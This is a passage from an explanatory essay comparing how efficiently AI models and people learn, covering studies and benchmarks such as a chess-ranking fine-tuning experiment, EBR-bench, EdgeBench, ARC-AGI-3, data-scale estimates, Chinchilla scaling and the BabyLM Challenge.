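| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

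These models had practised chaining, so their success on longer chains is a modest extension of what they learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what carries over from training using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and use arrangements of operations they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones. They kept struggling when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 + (3 × (5 + 7)), probably because the model has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

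Skills are harder to combine when they have to be merged rather than used one after another. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the edge of what the starting model can do. It also cites a proof that a model can't improve under this kind of training if it never produces a correct answer. That holds for a single problem, but a model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on two-step chains can raise its success rate on three-step chains from almost zero to a level high enough for learning to begin. AlphaZero is an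 extreme case, because its opponent improved along with it.

### Problems that no person had solved

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. The solutions could not have been in the training text, so these systems can do more than repeat what people wrote. These results don't settle whether reinforcement learning added the ability, because the model before that training might have found the same solutions with enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct one.

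A proof checker supplies some of the information in such a search. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts. The checker provides the roughly 20 bits needed to pick that proof out of a million candidates. If the proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model can choose from 100,000 tokens at each position, singling out one text of that length takes about 16,600 bits. The model's own knowledge of mathematics therefore supplies nearly all of the information, but without the checker nobody would know which attempt to keep. If the model then trains on the proof, what it learns comes partly from its own knowledge and partly from the checker.

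Mathematics is also where a system can go furthest without new facts, because a theorem follows from its axioms as a sudoku solution follows from the grid. Finding a proof takes computation, and more practice can shorten the search. Practice can't give a model the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the model could deduce it from information it already had.

To test this directly, researchers could give the starting model the same checker, the same tools and as much computing as the trained model used for training and search combined. If the starting model also found the proof, training would have reduced the computing needed to use an existing ability. If it failed in repeated searches of that size, the case that training added a new ability would be much stronger.

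## People and models learning the same task

Comparing a model before and after training can show what the training added, but not whether the model learned quickly by human standards. Judging that requires people and models to start from the same material. Few experiments do this, and most of those test what a model learns from its prompt or its own notes, without any change to its weights.

### A ranking of five chess players

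The clearest comparison of fine-tuning with human learning is *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), by the Stanford psychologists Han and McClelland. They made up rankings of five famous Americans by chess skill. Each ranking put three presidents (Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) in first, third and fifth place, and Einstein and Elvis Presley in second and fourth.

Suppose the ranking is Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners see statements only about neighbors in the ranking and mark each one true or false. They might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", but never a statement about that pair with Einstein named first. Four pairs of neighbors give eight statements to learn. The test has 40 statements: the original eight, those eight with the names swapped, and 24 about people who aren't neighbors, such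 as Lincoln and Kennedy.

Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online, who went through the eight statements 20 times. After each answer, the screen showed for 1.5 seconds whether it was right. The participants also answered arithmetic questions during the practice, and 20 more between the practice and the test. Han and McClelland used LoRA to fine-tune DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same statements, going through them 75 times. They did five runs of each model for each of the 12 possible rankings. In a separate experiment, they put the statements and answers in the prompt without changing the models' weights.

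| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% | Statements seen by then | Test accuracy, Einstein above Presley | Test accuracy, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, in context | 2 or fewer | 16 or fewer | Below people | Below people |
| People | 10 | 80 | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Models, fine-tuned | 35 | 280 | 78.5% | 72.8% |

By the end of practice, the fine-tuned models marked every practised statement correctly, while people averaged about 97%. On the test, the fine-tuned models did no better than chance when the names were swapped, while people did well on every kind of statement.

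Berglund and colleagues had named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. Fine-tuning makes "true" more likely after one particular sentence, but the loss doesn't include the reversed sentence with the same meaning. A model that has the original sentence in its prompt can work out the reversed version, which is one reason in-context learning did better here. Psychologists couldn't assume that people would pass this part, since they have argued for decades over how well people recall learned pairs backwards.

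The fine-tuned models scored between chance and a perfect score on people one or two places apart in the ranking. They did better on the top and bottom names. Han and McClelland suspect that the ends of a ranking are easier to learn. A model could get those statements right by knowing only that Lincoln plays well and Roosevelt plays badly.

The two columns of test scores show how much prior expectations mattered. Most people would expect Einstein to beat Presley at chess, and most models would presumably predict the same. Models did significantly worse when the ranking contradicted that expectation, even with all the statements in the prompt. People's scores dropped too, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

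#### Why people did better

Many participants had combined the separate statements into a single ranking. In a survey afterwards, 29 of the 54 people in the final analysis said they had a ranking firmly in mind while learning, and 37 said they had one while taking the test. Those with a ranking scored about ten points higher than the rest and answered faster, especially on questions about people who weren't neighbors. These are self-reports, and people who find the task easy may also be more likely to form a ranking, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference.

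An experiment with Llama 3.1 supports the idea, though. When Han and McClelland replaced the statements in its prompt with one line giving the whole ranking, the model answered almost everything correctly. It could use a ranking but hadn't made one for itself, even when the prompt told it to reason before answering.

EntiGraph and SEAL add this step by having a model write out the implications of a document before training on them. A model that first wrote down the reversed statements and the full order might generalize much better after fine-tuning. Han and McClelland didn't test this, so how much of the gap it would close is unknown.

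#### How far to trust the speeds

Fine-tuning took 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, far less than the million-fold human advantage in some estimates. But the ratio depends heavily on the training settings. Han and McClelland tried eight combinations of two LoRA settings and report only one initial learning rate. Each training batch also contained all eight statements plus two fillers, so 35 repetitions probably meant only 35 weight updates, whereas people got feedback after every statement. Smaller batches or a different learning rate might have reduced the number of repetitions needed.

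The human figures leave out 18 of the 72 people for failing to learn the task. Han and McClelland dropped anyone who scored under 80% in the last four rounds of practice. In the worst case, if all 18 had guessed throughout the test, the average for people would have been about 79%, against about 76% for the fine-tuned models. Much of the overall gap could therefore depend on the exclusions. The human lead on reversed statements is more certain, because the models had learned nothing there.

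The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning a model on bare statements can store them without making them usable. It is weaker evidence about how today's models would score, because its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much less capable.

### Learning from practice without changing weights

Most later comparisons use games, because a player can repeat them and a program can keep score. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "test-time learning" for what such games measure, which is getting better at a task while doing it, after training has ended. The agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) keeps earlier games in its prompt. When the prompt fills up, software condenses it into a summary. The agent may also keep notes in files.

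This is more like a person with no long-term memory relying on a notebook while playing than like ordinary human practice. It can still be useful, and it can fail in ways that ordinary practice does not.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (August 2026) compared how people and agents changed their play in three games. A beginner often takes whichever move looks best right now, while a better player gives up small gains for a stronger position later. People made this shift fairly steadily as they played. Four "self-evolving" agents (CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank), designed to turn past games into better strategies, made it only occasionally. Their final scores were also lower than people's, but it is more telling that they found better moves and then went back to worse ones.

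*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) found something similar when college students and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. After an episode that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. People also varied their play more. The similarity between actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, so agents were more likely to keep using a strategy that worked tolerably well.

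The best student scored higher than any of the agents. This comparison favors people because it uses only the top student, and the figures on recovery come from only the top three. The agents did better in games that reward long sequences of actions or exact calculation, and worse in games where the player has to think of a new approach.

A third benchmark, *S3Gym*, has agents test and judge themselves in seven text games. It compares keeping the full history in the prompt, keeping a summary, and training the model further, which makes it unusual in including weight changes. Improvement depended heavily on the game and often failed to carry over. A model could recognise that it had won without learning a strategy it could use again. This limits the practical value of the generation-verification gap, because judging past attempts well helps only if the model can use those judgments to make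 better attempts.

### Earthborne Rangers

The research organisation Epoch AI runs the most closely documented of these comparisons, and its results changed completely within half a year. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The game involves little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably didn't memorise it in training. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through it once.

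#### No improvement in July 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave agents the rulebook, the map and a card database, and had them play the game 10 or 30 times. The instructions encouraged them to take notes, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so they could use the earlier ones to explore. Over 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at roughly the same level, far below the 20 objectives an expert completes. They did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

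The agents kept making the same tactical mistake. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

An expert uses few resources to deal with threats before going after an objective. The agents often ignored threats, and so had about half as many rounds to play. They also explored little. Players build their own decks, and a strong deck might score twice as much as a weak one, but each model used a single one of the 32 broad deck types in between 50% and 100% of its exploratory playthroughs.

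Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more explicit guide helped more, so the original advice may have been hard to follow.

#### How the benchmark scores learning

The human comparison in the July result used one expert's scores. Over the following weeks, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* project had 15 people play through a text interface much like the agents'. They were paid $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

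A learning score measures how much practice helped. For people, it is the better of the last two playthroughs minus the better of the first two. An agent can start over with no memory, so Epoch AI runs it once for ten playthroughs and once for only two, and compares the last two playthroughs of the longer run with the two from the shorter run.

Suppose a person's best early score is 5 and best late score is 11, for a learning score of 6. If they could have scored 7 at the start by playing to win instead of exploring, the comparable figure would be 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may inflate human learning in this way, although transcripts show people making an honest effort from the start. The method may also understate human learning, because some participants already knew the game and had less to learn.

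Small changes to the agents' setup also affect their scores. When the summary software condensed the prompt at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a gain of nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, concluded in July that the setup probably held the agents back. The agents never fixed contradictions in their notes, which filled up with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors wanted the agents to have regular sessions for tidying their notes and to be warned before the prompt was condensed. Epoch AI declined because it considered keeping one's notes in order part of learning on the job. Both positions are reasonable, but the auditors' version would come closer to measuring the most a model can learn, while Epoch's comes closer to measuring what a user would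 get without special effort.

#### One card, then general improvement

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported on October 7 that it had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems that make the game hard. The best human player had also used it, and earlier models had played it without identifying how strong it was.

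Epoch AI removed the card from the benchmark on September 22 because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find a single trick. Finding the trick is arguably learning too, but a perfect final score doesn't show when the model found it. An agent that spots a powerful card while reading the card database has learned nothing from playing.

The learning scores are better evidence, and they also rose. In July they had been close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

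By early December, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's larger gain had come in only one setting, which may be why it isn't on the list. "Almost as much" is not a precise ratio, because the comparison included 13 people and used different calculations for people and models. Still, the July claim that models don't get better at this game with practice no longer holds.

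### Learning curves over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, measures practice in hours. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, and can test its work freely and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback. The task designers recorded how long experts would need, which averaged 57.2 hours per task. They did not measure how people's scores rise over time, so the benchmark compares models only with one another.

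| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

These are averages, out of 100, of the best score each agent has reached so far. Opus gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 in the last two. The averages follow this curve closely:

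S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

This is the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with hours (t) in place of the amount of compute and a starting score of zero. S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half of S_max, and β is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the later scores to within one point on average.

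*EdgeBench* explains the shape by treating each task as a network of parts, where finishing one part makes related parts easier. If x is the share of the attainable score reached so far, then:

dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because there is little finished work to build on, fastest at x = 0.5, and slow at the end because few parts remain. It depends on the logarithm of time, assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed.

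The evidence that the curve flattens is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why it does. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390. Progress on individual tasks looks nothing like the average, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. A best-so-far score also can't fall, which makes any average over many tasks look smooth.

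A rising best score could come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. *EdgeBench* tested this on 17 tasks with Opus 4.8. One continuous 12-hour run reached 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs reached 36.1. Keeping the experience from earlier hours therefore added 6.9 points, but the best separate run still reached 84% of the continuous run's score.

Progress can be uneven. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the detectors' data. It submitted 224 versions and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 versions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Much of its progress came after it saw from the judge's breakdown of the score which part was weakest and concentrated on that part.

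According to the benchmark, agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. This estimate compares how many points models gain in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same. By this measure, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so they weren't just submitting more often. But a newer model may know more about a subject even if its first attempt scores no higher, and may need only a hint from the judge to use that knowledge. In that case, part of what the benchmark counts as learning took place in training.

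### Actions compared with a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring sample efficiency in the strict sense. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline. A model that finishes a level after a lot of trial and error scores lower than one that needs as few actions as a person.

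When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the picture was very different:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
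| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

Willison (2026) gives both September scores. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives Fable's November score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for these notes, recording the level, the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the remaining steps. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In September, this raised the same model's score by 37 points, so a low score on the standard setup can reflect lost working memory as much as slow learning.

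Counting actions also leaves out the reasoning between them. A model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. A person can stop and think too, though not at that length. A score of 100% means that the model needed about as few actions as the human baseline, but it doesn't show whether the model could have used less computation or whether its weights would learn as quickly from the same experience. The rise in scores since March came from newer models rather than from a single model improving, and developers may have trained the newer ones on similar puzzles.

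### What each test measures

| Test | Where the model keeps what it learns | Unit of practice | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ranking, fine-tuned | Weights | Repetitions of eight statements | 54 people, same statements |
| Chess ranking, in context | Prompt | Repetitions of eight statements | 54 people, same statements |
| Unfamiliar games with students | Mostly prompt and stored strategies | Games or episodes | Students, same games |
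| Seven text games | Prompt, summary or weights | Self-judged attempts | None |
| Earthborne Rangers | Notes and summaries | Playthroughs | 13 people, nearly the same interface |
| Twelve-hour tasks | Files, notes and prompt | Hours | Expert hours only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Notes, or notes and preserved reasoning | Actions | Human action counts |

Training on self-generated data depends on learning in which experience changes a model's weights. Of the tests with a human comparison, only the fine-tuning half of the chess experiment clearly measures this kind of learning. The rapid gains of late 2026 on Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 were in how well models use notes and context.

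## How large the human advantage is and what may explain it

In the chess-ranking experiment, fine-tuned models needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people did. The human advantage is far larger in estimates that cover a lifetime of learning. In the best-known estimate, from *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel compared the roughly 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. Patel called this close to a million-fold difference.

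### Checking the million-fold estimate

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone awake 16 hours a day would take in about 210 million words in the roughly 105,000 waking hours before age 18. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so this is about 280 million tokens. Treating words and tokens as the same makes little difference.

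The ratio depends more on the size of the model's training set. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure of 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. The Qwen3 models used in many self-training experiments were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times the human figure.

These ratios compare how much data each learner used, not how much it needed. A model's training text covers medicine, law and dozens of languages. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a weak model from 2024 knew about far more subjects than any person. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to learn only what an 18-year-old knows.

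Patel's second comparison is with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. To check Patel's claim, the table converts the distances the companies' cars have driven into hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

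| Company | Distance driven | Hours | Compared with 20 hours | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 200 million miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 10 billion miles | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Tesla's total mileage fits Patel's claim, but Waymo's falls short unless one adds the billions of miles it has driven in simulation. Neither total shows how much driving the cars needed in order to learn, because they kept adding miles after they could drive well. The companies also need cars that drive more safely than a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

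Patel also argues that models learn slowly even after pretraining. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for each skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. Some runs use far fewer attempts, such as the 32 per problem at Thinking Machines. The evidence about experts comes from job advertisements and the revenues of companies that sell training data, so it shows how much data developers buy. They may buy far more than a model needs to learn a skill, since a slightly more reliable model can be worth a great deal to them. Je and Raffel found that 50 examples were enough to improve a model on some tasks.

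### Evolution as earlier training

Patel argues against counting evolution's shaping of the brain as the human equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small to store what a pretrained model stores. His essay gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 0.75 gigabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so carries 2 bits. The smaller size strengthens his argument. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 of them.

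A small genome can still save a lot of learning. It can specify how the brain is laid out, how connections change with experience, and what a child finds rewarding, even though it can't list the strength of each connection. Short instructions can rule out many possibilities. For example, someone who knows that each number in a sequence is the sum of the two before it needs to see only two numbers to predict the rest. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, and disputes only that evolution did the learning itself.

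Curiosity is one candidate for such an inherited goal. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reports that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a form of curiosity to a virtual robot, which then learned language twice as fast. But it would take 17 or 18 such doublings to account for a factor of 180,000.

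### What the senses add

Language is a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all the senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would be only 360 times as much.

A child takes in more data than a collection of 40 trillion tokens contains if we count bits instead of tokens. A person's eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information per second, which adds up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12. The 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one-fifteenth as much.

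But most of what the eyes send is easy to predict from what they sent a moment earlier. Gwern gives the example of sitting in a room and looking at a computer screen, and argues that the raw data rate therefore means very little. Researchers who have tried to measure how much information an image contains usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

People who are blind or deaf provide a better test. Patel notes that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in well under 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind. Byrnes roughly estimates that over 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a child blind from birth receives less than a sixth as much information as the text collection holds, and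 still learns to speak and reason.

This evidence shows that people don't need vision to become intelligent, but the senses together may still contribute a lot, because blind children learn from touch, sound and movement. Byrnes also points out that anyone who includes what children see in the comparison should include the images and video that models train on.

### The size of the brain

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any model. If one synapse counts as one weight, its 100 trillion synapses make it about 20 times the size of a leading model, which Patel puts at roughly 5 trillion weights. (The equivalence is a guess, and a synapse may do more or less work than a weight.)

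Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the benefit of size in a 2022 paper usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. They trained hundreds of models and fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, a and b are constants. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

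Training takes computing roughly in proportion to N × D. A developer gets the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing when a small percentage increase in N helps exactly as much as the same increase in D. This happens when:

a × A / Nᵃ = b × B / Dᵇ

At that point, the size term is b/a times the data term. If the model then grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returns to where it was. The amount of data needed therefore falls by a factor of:

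(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The table applies this to the original constants and to those from a 2024 reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| | Original constants | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Size term as a multiple of the data term | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Reduction in data with 20 times as many weights | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Reduction in data with unlimited weights | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

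Patel's figure of about ten is therefore slightly too high. If a compute-optimal model had used 180,000 times as much language as a person, a model of unlimited size would still need about 20,000 times as much. Patel concludes that people follow a different scaling curve.

The calculation assumes that the model starts with the best balance of size and data, but many models are much smaller than that balance requires for the amount of text they train on. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The same formula predicts that with unlimited weights it would have needed about 55 times less data using the original constants, and about 165 times less using the later ones. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, but they show that size can matter more than the standard calculation suggests.

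Model size probably matters most for self-driving cars, where the model has to fit on the vehicle's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The human brain has about 3,000 times that many synapses. A company with such a small model has to make up for its size with more data.

The formula also doesn't directly describe people, since it measures how well models predict text. One reader of Patel's essay objected that people would predict text far worse than models, so they can't be placed on the same curve. Another pointed out that a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in skill, and that a model past some threshold might learn new tasks much faster.

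### Learning from the prompt

The first of these readers proposed in-context learning as a fairer comparison. A teenager learning to drive already knows about roads, objects and other people, and a pretrained model that reads a new programming manual also starts with useful knowledge. Models can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, and they have learned to translate a little-known language from a book in the prompt. By this measure they look about as quick as people, or quicker, as in the chess experiment and on ARC-AGI-3. Patel's list of objections does not include this one.

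Comparing only the last stage of learning leaves out the data used in the earlier stages. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on up to 100 million words were too weak at in-context learning, or learning from a prompt, for it to be used in the tests. The paper cites earlier work in which the parts of a model responsible for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 9 to 18 times the 280 million tokens of language a person encounters by adulthood. A model's ability to learn quickly from a prompt therefore comes from training on a large amount of data, and doesn't show that the model could have gained that ability with less.

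A model also loses what it learned in context once that context ends, while a teenager who has learned to drive can still drive the next day. In-context learning is good evidence that models can adapt quickly, but it doesn't remove the human advantage in lasting learning.

### How much people rely on what they already know

Some defenders of current methods argue that most of the gap disappears once both learners start with comparable knowledge. Their best evidence comes from Dubey and colleagues (2018), who measured how much people's existing knowledge helps them in a simple video game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and picks up a key to open a door. Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues one at a time by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks, adding distracting blocks, hiding which surfaces a player could stand on, making similar things look different,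 and turning the game on its side.

Most of these changes slowed people down. When the main visual cues about objects were all hidden at once, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20, and people moved almost at random. A curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller version of the game, was hardly affected by losing most of these cues because it had never used them, but it did get slower when similar things no longer looked alike.

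Hiding the cues made people about ten times slower, a large effect but far less than a millionfold. This slowdown probably understates the value of earlier learning, because the players still knew how to use the controls and expected objects to stay where they were.

Useful expectations can come from sources other than human experience. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model on about 160 million tokens describing grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. The rule differed between grids, so the model had to infer it from the pattern. When the model then trained on ordinary text, it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text.

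Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's practice with a self-driving company's data is unfair. But he says that no existing general learning program could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that if this were possible, someone would have built such a program by now, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

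A defender of current methods replied that such a program might be too big for a car's computer, and estimated that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would have about a 60% chance of success with two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has run the experiment, and the 60% is a personal guess. Two years is also far more than 30 hours, so even success would leave much of Byrnes's argument unanswered.

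### Practice in imagination

The game-playing system in that exchange was EfficientZero V2 (2024). It builds a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and uses it to try out moves before choosing one. It also goes back over old games with its latest model and learns from them again.

EfficientZero V2 had about two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the games. A few very high scores raised the average, such as about 62,000 in Asterix, where people scored 8,500. In Private Eye, it scored only 100, while people scored about 70,000. It generally does well when rewards come often and badly when a player has to explore for a long time before earning any. People's expectations about things like keys and doors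 help most in those games with long exploration.

Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), took this further in Minecraft, a game in which finding a diamond takes thousands of actions. The system learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside that model. It found diamonds without any practice in the real game, and did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. In a separate test, only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of which keys the player pressed, but the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

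Whether these systems learn from little data depends on whether imagined practice counts as data. Byrnes thinks it should when the aim is to compare machines with people. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million or so, the simulated games would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally also isn't taking in much else, so the replay mostly replaces new experience, whereas a computer can add years of imagined play overnight.

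It seems reasonable to count only real experience when it is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, as with driving or laboratory work. Counting all practice, real and imagined, gives a better idea of how much computing a method needs and how closely its learning resembles a person's.

Self-generated training data raises the same difficulty. Each of a model's rollouts on a mathematics problem is checked against an answer key, which makes it more like a real attempt than an imagined one. But rollouts require only computing, so one could also treat them as thinking and count only the problem. People make uncounted attempts too, since a student may try several approaches silently before writing anything down.

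### Learning language from a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, comes closer to a fair test by limiting the amount of text. Teams train models from scratch on up to 10 million or 100 million words. The 2026 round adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected the best results:

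| Learner | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | About 90% |
| Adults' combined judgments | – | 96% |

Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. GPT-BERT, trained on twice that much text, comes close to individual adults, so the human advantage in common grammar appears to be far smaller than a million-fold. In the 2025 round, Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Large models evidently learn mostly things other than common grammar from their trillions of extra training tokens.

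GPT-BERT, which trains on both predicting the next word and filling in missing words, also scored higher with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million. On this test, at least, a better training method helped more than having ten times as much text.

The word limits make the models look more data-efficient than they are, though, because teams can train on the same text many times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) separates the size of a text collection from exposure, the total words read, including repeats. Since 2025, the rules have capped exposure at ten times the collection limit. In the larger track, the cap is 1 billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. GPT-BERT's scores in the table date from 2024, before the cap. The organisers had argued that people also return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no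 evidence that this works like rereading the whole text.

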